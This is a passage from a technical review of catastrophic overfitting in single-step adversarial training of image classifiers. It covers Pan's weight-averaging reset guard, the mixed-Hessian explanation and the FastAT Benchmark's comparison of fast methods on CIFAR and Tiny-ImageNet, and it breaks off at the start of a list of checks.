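Zhao and colleagues based their weight penalty on networks that had already collapsed. Pan followed the weights during the collapse itself, by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with plain FGSM and saving two sets of weights every 100 batches. One set was the current weights, $w$. The other was their weight average (EMA), $\bar w$, which changes slightly after every batch:

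$$\bar w\leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w$$

About 5% of the average comes from the last 100 batches and 39% from the last 1,000.

The network's batch normalization layers rescale their inputs using stored statistics, which don't match the averaged weights. Pan therefore recomputed these statistics on 4,096 training images before each test. Without this step, the averaged network classified images no better than guessing.

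With three random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. The table shows two checkpoints from one run, 100 batches apart. The cosine compares the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack.

| | Before the collapse | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the two attacks | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The average kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout, and its cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. In a run with checkpoints every 25 batches, the fall in robust accuracy took 75 batches.

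100 batches replace only a twentieth of the average, so much of its resistance is just delay, and longer runs are better evidence. From an earlier benchmark, Pan looked at 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights had collapsed. The average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of them and did not collapse within the 100 epochs of training in the other seven. With 128 images per batch, about two thirds of the average has been replaced after six epochs, so delay alone can't easily explain those seven runs. But on CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check, between 1 and 29 epochs after the current weights.

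### The interpolation test

To find out whether the training loss registers the change, Pan moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w)$$

This gives the average at α = 0 and the current weights at α = 1. Pan did this for twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after, and recomputed the FGSM attack at each value of α.

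The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along every path, and the collapsed weights did not have a lower loss than the average. On the six paths that ended at collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, so a network that started at 45% would end at 10% to 14%. Most of the fall came late, between α of about 0.6 and 0.8.

Pan calls such a direction blind. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $R$ the accuracy under PGD-10, a direction $v$ is blind when

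$$|\mathcal{L}(w+\alpha v)-\mathcal{L}(w)|\le a\,\alpha,\qquad |R(w+\alpha v)-R(w)|\ge b\,\alpha$$

and $b$ is much larger than $a$. On the measured paths it was about ten times larger.

The 7.5% change in loss is larger than it looks. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the target evenly over the ten classes, so the true class has a target of 64% and every other class 4%. No prediction can bring this loss below 1.44, and giving every class equal probability results in a loss of 2.30. If the loss is 1.9, a 7.5% change is 0.14, or about a sixth of the range between those two values. Accuracy can fall to zero, so comparing the percentage changes in loss and accuracy exaggerates the contrast.

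The paths also start from the averaged weights, whereas training moved from one set of current weights to the next. Averaged weights often have a lower loss than current ones, so these paths could miss a fall in the current weights' loss during the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, test accuracy under FGSM doubled as the network collapsed, which suggests that the FGSM loss did fall. Tramèr and colleagues' explanation also requires that disabling the attack can lower the training loss. The interpolation test shows that a robust network and a collapsed one can have similar training losses, but it doesn't rule out that the loss fell as training moved from one to the other.

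### Three propositions about the drift

Pan summarizes the mechanism in three informal propositions:

1. Training does not correct blind drift. The average weight update along a direction is proportional to the slope of the loss in that direction. Along a blind direction the slope is nearly zero, so random noise in the gradients moves the weights and nothing pushes them back.
2. Averaging removes most of the drift. This assumes that the noise has no persistent bias towards one side. After $T$ steps, the squared displacement of the current weights grows in proportion to $T$, while that of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/T$.
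3. Resetting the weights to their average is safe. It discards the blind displacement, which hardly affects the training loss, and restores robustness.

The second proposition combines two incompatible kinds of drift. If random steps add up, the mean squared displacement grows with $T$ for both the weights and their average, and the average's is about a third as large. After 300 steps of size 1 in random directions, it is 300 for the current position and about 100 for the average of all the positions. A $1/T$ decline would require the weights to fluctuate around a fixed point. If the weights wander instead, an average with a fixed decay rate follows them with a lag, which fits the runs in which the average collapsed some epochs later.

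The assumption about bias also fails for the runs in which Pan measured the drift. Pan says that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias that eventually drags the average along, and that the assumption holds only for the modified training method described below. That bias pushes the weights, so random noise can't be the whole cause in plain FGSM training. A purely random drift would also be unlikely to produce a collapse within the same three epochs for all three seeds.

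As an example of a blind direction, Pan suggests a change to the last layer that increases the correct class's lead in raw score without changing any prediction. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks exponentially as this lead grows, so training soon has little effect on it. Attacks with few steps also stall because the loss is so flat. With label smoothing of 0.4, however, the loss rises once the correct class leads nine equally scored classes by more than about 2.8, so training would counteract the change. Pan presents the example as a sketch and does not prove that such directions exist in full-sized networks.

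### Warning signs before the fall

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen gradient alignment and robust accuracy fall within the same epoch, so it was unclear which fell first. Pan's cosine, a related measure, fell before robust accuracy when both were recorded every 50 batches. In three seeds, it declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD-10 dropped. The direction of the single-step attack was therefore getting worse while the network was still robust. This is consistent with the failing attack causing the loss of robustness, although an earlier change in the network could have caused both.

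An epoch has about 380 batches, so measurements taken once per epoch usually miss this decline. Pan tested the benchmark's epoch-level records for two general warning signs of sudden change, a rise in variance and a rise in the correlation between successive values, but they gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapses. The gap between accuracy under FGSM and under PGD was no better as a warning sign, because healthy runs also had gaps of 15 points.

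The same two signs were much clearer at batch level. Over the last 3,000 batches before the fall, the variance of the cosine rose by a factor of 150 to 280 in two seeds, and the correlation between successive values rose from about 0.7 to 0.88. Physicists and ecologists associate this pattern with systems close to a tipping point. Some of the rise may reflect the cosine's final decline, since a steady decline also increases both quantities.

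*SORA* introduces another measure for tracking catastrophic overfitting, PertAlign, which adds no computation to training.

An attack that takes little compute can't replace these measures. The collapsed network, for example, had 86% accuracy under three-step PGD. Three steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from its starting point, and the gradients at the start no longer point towards harmful perturbations. PGD-10 can recompute the gradient more times after leaving the region where it is misleading.

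### Which images and which weights change first

Pan also followed 1,000 validation images individually, starting the PGD-10 attack from the same point at every checkpoint. An image counted as lost once the attack had succeeded at three checkpoints in a row. About 16% of the initially robust images were lost at least 100 batches before the median image, so the collapse begins before it is obvious in the overall accuracy.

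The images lost early started with a smaller lead for the correct class (a median raw-score difference of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the others). A second, independently trained network lost the images in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48). Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues had linked catastrophic overfitting to images with low confidence or large gradients. Pan's result fits theirs but doesn't show that these images start the collapse, because any weakening of the network would affect the images closest to a decision boundary first.

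The change in the weights was more spread out. Eight convolutional layers in the later half of the network accounted for 58% of the squared change. Pan took a collapsed network with 4.3% accuracy under PGD-10 and restored the earlier weights in the 20% of its weight arrays that had changed most. Accuracy rose only to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Restoring an equally large random selection instead lowered accuracy from 4.3% to 1.0%.

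This is some evidence against a small, separate pathway like the one Zhao and colleagues proposed. It isn't decisive, because the restored layers have to work with layers that have since changed, and that mismatch could itself do harm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had also failed to trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Since the average stays robust for longer, Pan uses it to replace the current weights after a collapse. The guard, as Pan calls this rule, works at the end of each epoch:

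1. Measure the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images.
2. Subtract it from the best value so far.
3. If the difference is more than 8 percentage points, replace the current weights with their average.
4. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and allow no more than five resets per run.

If the best value so far is 55%, a fall to 48% has no effect and a fall to 46% causes a reset. This needs no extra computation, because the benchmark's protocol already measures this accuracy to choose which version of the network to keep. The guard acts too late to use the warning in the cosine, and it relies on the average still being robust when the epoch ends.

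Pan set the threshold at 8 points because healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best in 600 epochs, while the first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse was at least 9.6 points below. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for different thresholds.

| Threshold | AutoAttack accuracy in each run (%) | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 50.42, 49.90, 50.54 | Several unnecessary ones in every run |
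| 5 points | 50.72, 50.43, 50.57, 50.63 | No change from 8 points |
| 8 points | 50.19, 50.40, 50.61, 50.60 | In the third run only |
| 10 points | 7.94 | One epoch too late |
| 12 points | 50.40, 7.84 | Rescued one run of two |

The run at 10 points can be compared directly with the third run at 8 points because the two were identical up to epoch 18. The 8-point threshold triggered a reset at the next epoch, and the network finished with 50.61%. The 10-point threshold triggered a reset one epoch later, and the network finished with 7.94%.

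Pan attributes the failure to an average that already contained collapsed weights. One extra epoch would replace about 17% of that average. On the interpolation paths, moving 17% of the way towards collapsed weights did little harm, but those paths came from plain FGSM training, so the result may not apply here. The comparison shows that the guard has little time to act, but it doesn't establish exactly what changed in that epoch.

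Other runs tested whether the reset caused the rescue. Resetting the weights at epoch 18, regardless of any measurement, brought the same seed to 49.99% accuracy. Switching the training loss when the guard detected a fall, without resetting the weights, left accuracy at 7.05%.

Pan also tried pulling the weights gently towards their average throughout training, with a force that depended on how much the predictions of the current and averaged weights differed. Four of five runs ended above 50% accuracy, but the fifth collapsed to 7.14% because the predictions never differed enough to activate the pull. A pull two and a half times as strong ruined training, leaving accuracy at 8.15%. The average lags behind useful changes as well as harmful ones, so a constant pull towards it also slows learning.

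### The training loss beneath the guard

The guard works only if the average is robust, so Pan combined it with a single-step method designed to keep the average robust. The attack first moves every pixel value up or down by 4/255 at random, then takes an FGSM step of 8/255 and clips the total change to 8/255. When the FGSM step raises a value, the total change is therefore +8/255 if the random move was up and +4/255 if it was down.

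The training loss compares the network's raw scores for the clean image, $z_c$, with those for the attacked image, $z_a$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{CE}(z_c,y)+\frac{\gamma(t)}{B}\,\|Z_c-Z_a\|_*+m(t)\,\|z_c-z_a\|_2^2$$

The first term is cross-entropy with label smoothing, on clean images only. The other two compare the clean and attacked scores, so only they train the model to resist the attack. The middle term is the nuclear norm of the difference between the matrices $Z_c$ and $Z_a$, which hold the clean and attacked scores for all $B$ images in the batch. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how far the matrix extends in each of several perpendicular directions. The last term penalizes the squared difference between the clean and attacked scores for each image. The weights γ and $m$ increase linearly during training.

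For differences of a given overall size, the nuclear norm penalizes those spread across many directions more than those concentrated in a few, which is the opposite of what Pan says. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has a nuclear norm of 7, while a matrix of the same overall size with a single nonzero singular value of 5 has a nuclear norm of 5. The term therefore favours attacks that shift the scores of all images in the same few directions.

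Each training step runs the network forward three times, on the clean image, the randomly displaced image and the attacked image. A complete run took 1.05 hours. The most robust fast methods with two forward passes took 0.7 to 0.8 hours, and PGD training took about two. The CIFAR-10 runs also used a small extra penalty on the scores of the wrong classes, and on every second step the attack was chosen to raise the nuclear norm as well as the cross-entropy.

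The best weights differed between datasets. When γ rose to 4, the setting for CIFAR-10, one network reached only 11.2% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and another reached 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan then lowered the final γ to 1.25 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan also raised the final $m$ from 2.5 to 4.5 on CIFAR-100 but kept it at 2.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. With these settings, accuracy averaged 27.15% over four CIFAR-100 runs and 20.47% over three Tiny-ImageNet runs. The guard never reset the weights in those runs, so these scores don't measure its effect.

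### How many runs the guard rescued

Without the guard, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, with AutoAttack accuracies of 7.57% and 7.48%, while the other two averaged 50.67%. With the guard, all four runs stayed robust and averaged 50.45%. The guard therefore helps only by preventing collapses, not by making a healthy network more robust.

Only one of the four guarded runs needed a reset. Pan reports three resets for that run in the text and four in the table. The other seed that had collapsed without the guard didn't collapse this time, even though the guard never acted. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run changes its sequence of random numbers and can change which seeds collapse. So although collapses fell from two to none with the guard, it rescued only one run.

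The guard could not have prevented the collapse in that second seed. In the unguarded run, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2% and the cosine at 0.854, while test accuracy under PGD-50 fell to 25.6% and clean accuracy rose to 92.6%. Pan suggests that the network had memorized the validation images, which would be surprising because it should not have trained on them. Half of the collapses in the unguarded runs did not show up in the measurement the guard depends on.

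Another collapsed network had a misleading validation accuracy of 43.2% under PGD-10 but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Checking its cosine, which was 0.055, would have revealed the collapse. The other network's collapse did not show up in any validation measure that Pan tried.

Four runs without a collapse also leave the true failure rate very uncertain. If it were 53%, four successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time, so Pan gives 53% as the upper limit at 95% confidence. That limit is no lower than the failure rate observed without the guard.

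The guard did not rescue plain FGSM training, which reached 38.34% under AutoAttack, about what its weight average achieves without any resets. When Pan removed the limit on resets, the guard triggered 68 of them in 100 epochs, because the average was losing robustness too. The guard also failed in all three runs of a strongly coupled method without the clean forward pass, which ended between 5% and 8%.

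### The mixed Hessian

Pan's account describes where the weights go but not what pushes them there. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, proposes a cause: rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. This is the table of second derivatives that links the weights to the pixels:

$$M=\nabla_\theta\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

Each entry measures how much the gradient for one pixel changes when one weight changes. The size of this table is at most $L_{\theta x}$, Liu and colleagues' constant that made the adversarial loss harder to minimize at large bounds.

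A large mixed Hessian makes FGSM unstable because the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Suppose one pixel has a gradient of 0.001, the perturbation bound is 8/255, and an update lowers one weight by 0.001. If the corresponding entry of $M$ is 0.1, the gradient falls to 0.0009 and the pixel's perturbation stays at +8/255. If the entry is 5, the gradient becomes −0.004 and the perturbation flips to −8/255. When many pixels flip this way, the network faces a very different attack after each update.

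Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, had already connected this derivative to catastrophic overfitting. They wrote the change in the FGSM loss as the weights change in two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\ell(\theta,x+\delta)=\nabla_\theta\ell+\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\,\nabla_x\ell$$

The second part multiplies the mixed derivative by the derivative of the sign function, which is infinite where a pixel's gradient is exactly zero and zero everywhere else. They argue that near a minimum the two parts must cancel, so the ordinary update, $\nabla_\theta\ell$, must become enormous too. The argument is loose because FGSM training treats the perturbation as fixed when it updates the weights. It never computes the second part, so nothing steers it towards a point where the two cancel.

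Their measurements are more persuasive. In a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, three convolutional filters changed far more in the epoch of the collapse than in any other. The perturbations for a fixed batch of images also changed sharply from one epoch to the next. That jump disappeared when they zeroed the smallest 35% of gradient entries, the ones most likely to change sign, before taking the sign.

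Training with this rule, called ZeroGrad, prevented the collapse at 8/255. It reached 81.61% clean accuracy and 47.55% accuracy under PGD-50, close to GradAlign's 81.00% and 47.58%, without GradAlign's extra computation. A variant called MultiGrad computes the gradient from three random starting points and changes only the pixels where all three gradients have the same sign. It reached 47.85% under PGD-50.

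Both results fit the idea that unstable signs contribute to the collapse, but ZeroGrad also weakens the attack. The 35% of pixel values it leaves alone keep their random starting displacement, which shortens the perturbation to about 0.88 times the length of FGSM's. Wong and colleagues' stable random start shortens it by nearly the same amount.

The remedy in *A Training-Dynamics View* is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. For a loss that depends on the network's raw scores $z$, the mixed Hessian is

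$$M=J_\theta^{\top}H_zJ_x+\sum_k\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_k}\,\nabla_\theta\nabla_x z_k$$

where $J_\theta$ and $J_x$ record how fast the scores change with the weights and the pixels, and $H_z$ is the curvature of the loss in the scores. A KL penalty that compares predictions for an image and a slightly altered copy, as in TRADES, keeps the predictions from changing quickly with the pixels. This limits the first part of $M$, but the second could still grow.

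*A Training-Dynamics View* bases its claim on an analysis of training dynamics and on the success of this penalty. It reports that single-step training with the penalty consistently matches or exceeds the robustness of multi-step training, and that adding the penalty to multi-step training improves robustness further. The first result would be a large advance, since GradAlign, ELLE and N-FGSM all remained well behind PGD-10 at large bounds. But as with Zhao and colleagues' penalties, the fact that a penalty prevents the collapse is only weak evidence about what causes it. The gains in multi-step training suggest that the penalty also helps in other ways, since multi-step training does not normally suffer from catastrophic overfitting.

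### Are the two accounts compatible?

A flat training loss and a large mixed Hessian can exist together. Take the earlier one-dimensional example and let a weight θ control the height of the curve:

$$\ell(t)=c+4\theta\,t(1-t)$$

For any positive θ, FGSM steps from the original image at $t=0$ to the edge at $t=1$, where the loss is $c$. Changing θ doesn't affect the training loss, so θ is blind in Pan's sense. But the loss halfway along is $c+\theta$, so a larger θ makes the network more vulnerable. θ also changes the input gradient, since the slope at the original image is 4θ and the mixed derivative there is 4.

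Measurements of curvature in the weights alone can miss this. In the example, the loss at the fixed point $t=1$ has no curvature in θ. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, estimate this curvature using a common simplification that ignores how the perturbation changes with the weights. They studied robust overfitting in multi-step training and found that curvature kept growing after the learning rate was cut, while robust test accuracy declined gradually.

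The two accounts differ more on how the weights reach the collapsed state. Pan describes a drift that training fails to correct, while Golgooni and colleagues describe a sudden large update. They recorded weight changes only once per epoch, so their measurements can't show which description is right. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that gradients become much larger when the network collapses, so the large weight change could result from the collapse. A growing mixed Hessian could also supply the persistent push that Pan's random drift lacks in plain FGSM training.

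Measuring the mixed Hessian every 25 or 50 batches in runs like Pan's would distinguish these possibilities. If it grows before the cosine starts to decline, a process that takes 200 to 300 batches, its growth could be disabling the attack. If it grows only afterwards, it is more likely another symptom.

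## Comparing more than twenty methods under one protocol

Single-step methods are hard to rank from the results in their own papers, because each paper uses its own network, schedule and test. De Jorge and colleagues measured 44.36% accuracy for N-FGSM under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while Pan and Yao measured 47.77% for the same method at the same bound. That difference is larger than the gaps between many competing methods.

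Pan and Yao published the FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to remove such differences. They rewrote 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training in one codebase and ran them all the same way.

### The protocol

The network is ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. Each run follows these steps:

1. Set aside 1,000 training images for validation (2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet). Use no extra or synthetic images.
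2. Train for 100 epochs in batches of 128, with label smoothing of 0.4 and a learning rate that rises and then falls.
3. Keep a weight average (EMA) with a decay of 0.9995.
4. After every epoch, measure accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images. At the end, keep the version with the highest score.
5. Test that version on the full test set with PGD, AutoAttack and the CR attack, a newer test that Pan and Yao helped develop.

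The comparison repeated each run with three random seeds and recorded training time and peak memory. The perturbation bound was 8/255, as Pan confirms in a later paper that uses the same protocol.

### Four of the leading methods

FGSM-PGI starts each attack from an earlier perturbation. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tracked how often the training attack fooled the network. The success rate dropped sharply at epoch 20 with plain FGSM and at epoch 74 with a random start, but it had no such drop in 110 epochs with two-step PGD. Two-step PGD is the same as FGSM from a starting point that is already adversarial, but finding that point requires computing an extra gradient. Jia and colleagues avoided that computation by reusing perturbations from the previous batch, from the same image in the previous epoch, or from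 all previous epochs combined.

The last version keeps a momentum $g$ for every pixel value of every image. If $s$ is the sign of the current gradient and η the current starting point, the updates are

$$g\leftarrow \mu g+s,\qquad \eta\leftarrow\Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\eta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g)\big)$$

With μ = 0.8, three upward gradients followed by a downward one leave $g$ at 0.95, so the starting point still moves up. The training loss also penalizes the squared difference between the network's predictions at the starting point and after the step. In Jia and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the momentum version ended with 49.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, versus 47.17% for the previous-batch version and 46.83% for the previous-epoch version. Storing the perturbations takes a lot of memory. In the benchmark, the method used 18.57 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, while plain FGSM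 used 4.56 GB.

The nuclear-norm penalty in Pan's training loss comes from NuAT, which Gaurang Sriramanan and co-authors introduced in 2021. NuAT combines that penalty with cross-entropy on the clean images.

LIET tries to remove label information from the perturbation. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, found that after a collapse, adding perturbations computed on certain images to other images made the network more likely to predict the intended class. This is close to the direct test missing from the comparison with backdoors. The effect depended heavily on the bound. Perturbations computed from a plain grey image scored 82% at 16/255 but only 54% at 8/255, on a measure where those computed from random noise scored about 50%.

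The method uses the grey image as follows:

1. For each class, compute an FGSM perturbation of the grey image with that class as its label.
2. Add the pattern for the correct class to each training image, or subtract it, with equal probability.
3. Take an FGSM step from there and clip the total change to the bound.
4. Train on the result, with a penalty on the difference between the clean and attacked predictions.

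LIET also uses an uneven form of label smoothing. It computes only one pattern per class and refreshes it every 10 or 20 batches, so the patterns add little computation.

FGSM-PCO mixes old and new adversarial examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, start from the adversarial version of the image from the previous epoch, $x_{\text{old}}$, and compute an FGSM step δ there. If λ is the probability that the network gives the true class after this step, their mixing rule simplifies to

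$$x_{\text{train}}=x_{\text{old}}+2(1-\lambda)\,\delta$$

If the new step lowers the true class's probability to 30%, the network trains on an image 1.4 steps away from the old one. If the attack has stopped working and the probability is still 95%, the image moves by only a tenth of a step, so the network trains mostly on the old image, which may still be harmful. The network recovered when Wang and colleagues switched to this method after plain FGSM training had collapsed at epoch 16.

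They also add a loss term that they say encourages consistent predictions before and after mixing. But one half of the term has a minus sign in their formula, so as written, that half rewards a difference between the mixed example and the new one.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows accuracy in per cent at a perturbation size of 8/255, averaged over three seeds, with the standard deviation for AutoAttack. SSAT, a method from Kim and colleagues, searches along the attack step.

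| Method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 54.17 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 54.63 | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 55.97 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72 | 55.82 | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 2,647 |
| FGSM-PCO | 84.69 | 54.18 | 48.52 ± 0.32 | 2,997 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 52.87 | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 53.07 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
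| PGD without weight averaging | 85.35 | 46.31 | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66 | 48.27 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| SSAT | 84.80 | 51.46 | 38.33 ± 1.55 | 2,121 |
| Plain FGSM | 69.17 | 42.49 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 1,996 |
| ELLE | 77.78 | 47.19 | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 2,943 |

NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI come within about half a point of the best PGD result and take roughly 40% as long to train. The three are only 0.21 points apart, so with three seeds their order means little. GradAlign takes 80% as long as PGD training and is 2.5 points less robust.

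Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this depends on whether PGD uses weight averaging. Of the 19 fast methods, 15 score higher under AutoAttack than PGD without weight averaging, but none scores higher than PGD with it. The fair comparison is to PGD with weight averaging, because the fast methods all use it. Averaging alone raises PGD's score by about six points.

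### Why plain FGSM scores above zero

Plain FGSM reaches 37.28% under AutoAttack here because two parts of the protocol hide its collapse. The exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights stays robust for longer than the current weights, and if the average collapses too, checkpoint selection picks an epoch from before it did. Pan describes the result as "EMA-rescued".

The selected network looks like one from a run that stopped early. Its clean and PGD-50 accuracies are both within four points of what Wong and colleagues got with early stopping.

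Wang and colleagues report results for both the best and the last checkpoint of each network, which shows how much checkpoint selection can hide. These are their AutoAttack accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Method | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 37.67 | 0.00 |
| GradAlign | 39.29 | 0.00 |
| FGSM-PGI, previous epoch | 45.66 | 25.16 |
| FGSM-PGI, momentum | 48.23 | 48.23 |
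| FGSM-PCO | 48.04 | 48.04 |

The benchmark's tables give only one version of each network, so readers can't tell which methods stayed stable and which collapsed later. Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging gives no method an advantage, since they apply it to all of them. But averaging can help a method whose weights collapse much more than one whose weights stay robust.

### Differences between seeds

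A large standard deviation can reveal a collapse that is hard to see from the average alone. On CIFAR-10, ELLE, the linearity penalty that avoids double backpropagation, has an average accuracy of 32.46% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. If two of the runs had about the same accuracy, the gap to the third is the standard deviation times √3, or about 44 points. That would put two runs near 47% and one near 3%.

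The same calculation gives the third run about 47% under PGD-10, 42% under PGD-20 and 37% under PGD-50. A fall from 47% to 3% as the attack gets stronger is typical of gradient masking. Selection by PGD-10 apparently chose a collapsed network because it still looked robust to that attack. The CR attack would also have understated the problem, since its results imply about 25% for this run.

One failed run doesn't show that ELLE is unreliable at every setting. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had found that ELLE collapses if its penalty weight is too low, and Pan and Yao do not report the weight they used. On Tiny-ImageNet, ELLE reached 18.81% with a standard deviation of only 0.21.

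Pan lists a similar case on Tiny-ImageNet for N-AAER, which penalizes attacked images that the network classifies more easily than the originals. N-AAER's accuracy is 8.74 ± 11.65%. These figures fit two runs, one at about 17% and the other at 0.5%, the accuracy of random guessing among 200 classes.

A small standard deviation is weaker evidence. Plain FGSM's standard deviation on CIFAR-10 is only 0.30 points, half that of GradAlign, because averaging and selection rescue all its runs in much the same way.

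Three runs are also too few to detect occasional failures. Wang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 ten times with each of five methods. Plain FGSM and random-start FGSM collapsed in all ten runs, GradAlign in nine, the momentum version of FGSM-PGI in six and FGSM-PCO in none. FGSM-PGI looked very stable in the benchmark's CIFAR-100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points, but the benchmark used a smaller network, so its result may not carry over to larger ones.

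### Changes in rank on harder datasets

Pan and Yao write that the ranking is broadly the same on all three datasets. NuAT is a clear exception. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 | 26.29 | 19.55 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
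| FGSM-PCO | 48.52 | 19.97 | 11.24 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |

NuAT is the best fast method on CIFAR-10 but the worst of all 21 methods on CIFAR-100, below even plain FGSM. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.39 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, its clean accuracy is 26.63%, while most other methods are above 40%.

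The likely cause is the weight of the nuclear-norm penalty, which Pan also had to lower on both harder datasets. In the LIET paper's experiments, NuAT reached 19.55% on Tiny-ImageNet, almost twice its benchmark score, with the same architecture and a very similar training recipe. The benchmark therefore ranks each method together with its settings, and a low rank may come from poor settings.

FGSM-PCO also falls behind, but its results look more like the effect of training on perturbations that are too weak than of a sudden collapse. On Tiny-ImageNet, it has 59.67% clean accuracy and little variation between seeds.

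On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET is 0.11 points ahead of PGD with weight averaging, which is less than the standard deviation of the PGD result. LIET took 11,463 seconds, compared with 28,573 for PGD. GradAlign took 35,944 seconds and reached only 17.87%.

### Where PGD and AutoAttack disagree

On CIFAR-10, SSAT has 51.46% accuracy under PGD-50, about five points more than PGD training without weight averaging. Under AutoAttack, SSAT has 38.33%, six points less than the same PGD training, so a comparison based on PGD attacks alone would rank the two methods in the wrong order.

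Accuracy is normally somewhat lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50. The gap is 3.7 points for PGD with weight averaging and about six for LIET and FGSM-PGI, but 13 for SSAT. LIET has the highest PGD-50 accuracy in the table, 1.8 points above PGD with weight averaging, but is less accurate than that method under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD therefore tends to overstate the robustness of fast methods.

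The gap between SSAT's accuracy under PGD-50 and under AutoAttack depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, it is only 4.3 points (23.10% versus 18.83%). A correction calculated on one dataset would be wrong on another, so each network needs its own AutoAttack test.

### Limits of the ranking

All the benchmark runs use a bound of 8/255, where even FGSM with a random start sometimes works. The ranking is very different at larger bounds. LIET's own evaluation also includes ResNet-18 models trained and tested on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. NuAT and FGSM-PGI, two of the three best fast methods in the benchmark, had 0.13% and 0.11% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM had 22.50%, LIET 25.22% and PGD with weight averaging 25.09%.

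De Jorge and colleagues also found, independently, that NuAT collapsed at larger bounds with its default attack. Its clean accuracy fell to 71.08% as the bound rose to 10/255, then climbed to 80.10% at 16/255, although training on stronger attacks should lower it. When they combined NuAT's penalty with N-FGSM's noise, the collapse disappeared and clean accuracy at 16/255 was 52.79%.

The datasets are also similar. *SORA* warns that repeated tuning on a few standard datasets can create an illusion of progress, and it adds two sets of medical images. On PathMNIST at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.77% for GradAlign, 10.43% for NuAT and 34.60% for ELLE, the benchmark's lowest scorer on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM also failed on PathMNIST, but on TissueMNIST it reached 48.15%, close to PGD-10's 48.56%. This comparison has its own bias because *SORA* was promoting a new method, but it shows that success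 on CIFAR-10 doesn't guarantee success on other datasets.

The comparison also lacks a two-step PGD (PGD-2) baseline. Judging by the number of gradients it needs, PGD-2 would take about 3,000 seconds on CIFAR-10, about as long as NuAT. On PathMNIST, PGD-2 reached 40.84% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than any single-step method it was compared with.

Chao Pan is first author on both the benchmark and LIET papers, and Xin Yao worked on both. They developed LIET with almost the same schedule, weight averaging and checkpoint selection as the benchmark's, so its settings suit the protocol better than those of methods designed for other recipes. Their code and results are public, so others can check the comparison, but nobody outside the group has yet tuned the competing methods for this protocol with equal care.

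### Judging a claim that a method prevents collapse

These results suggest seven checks:

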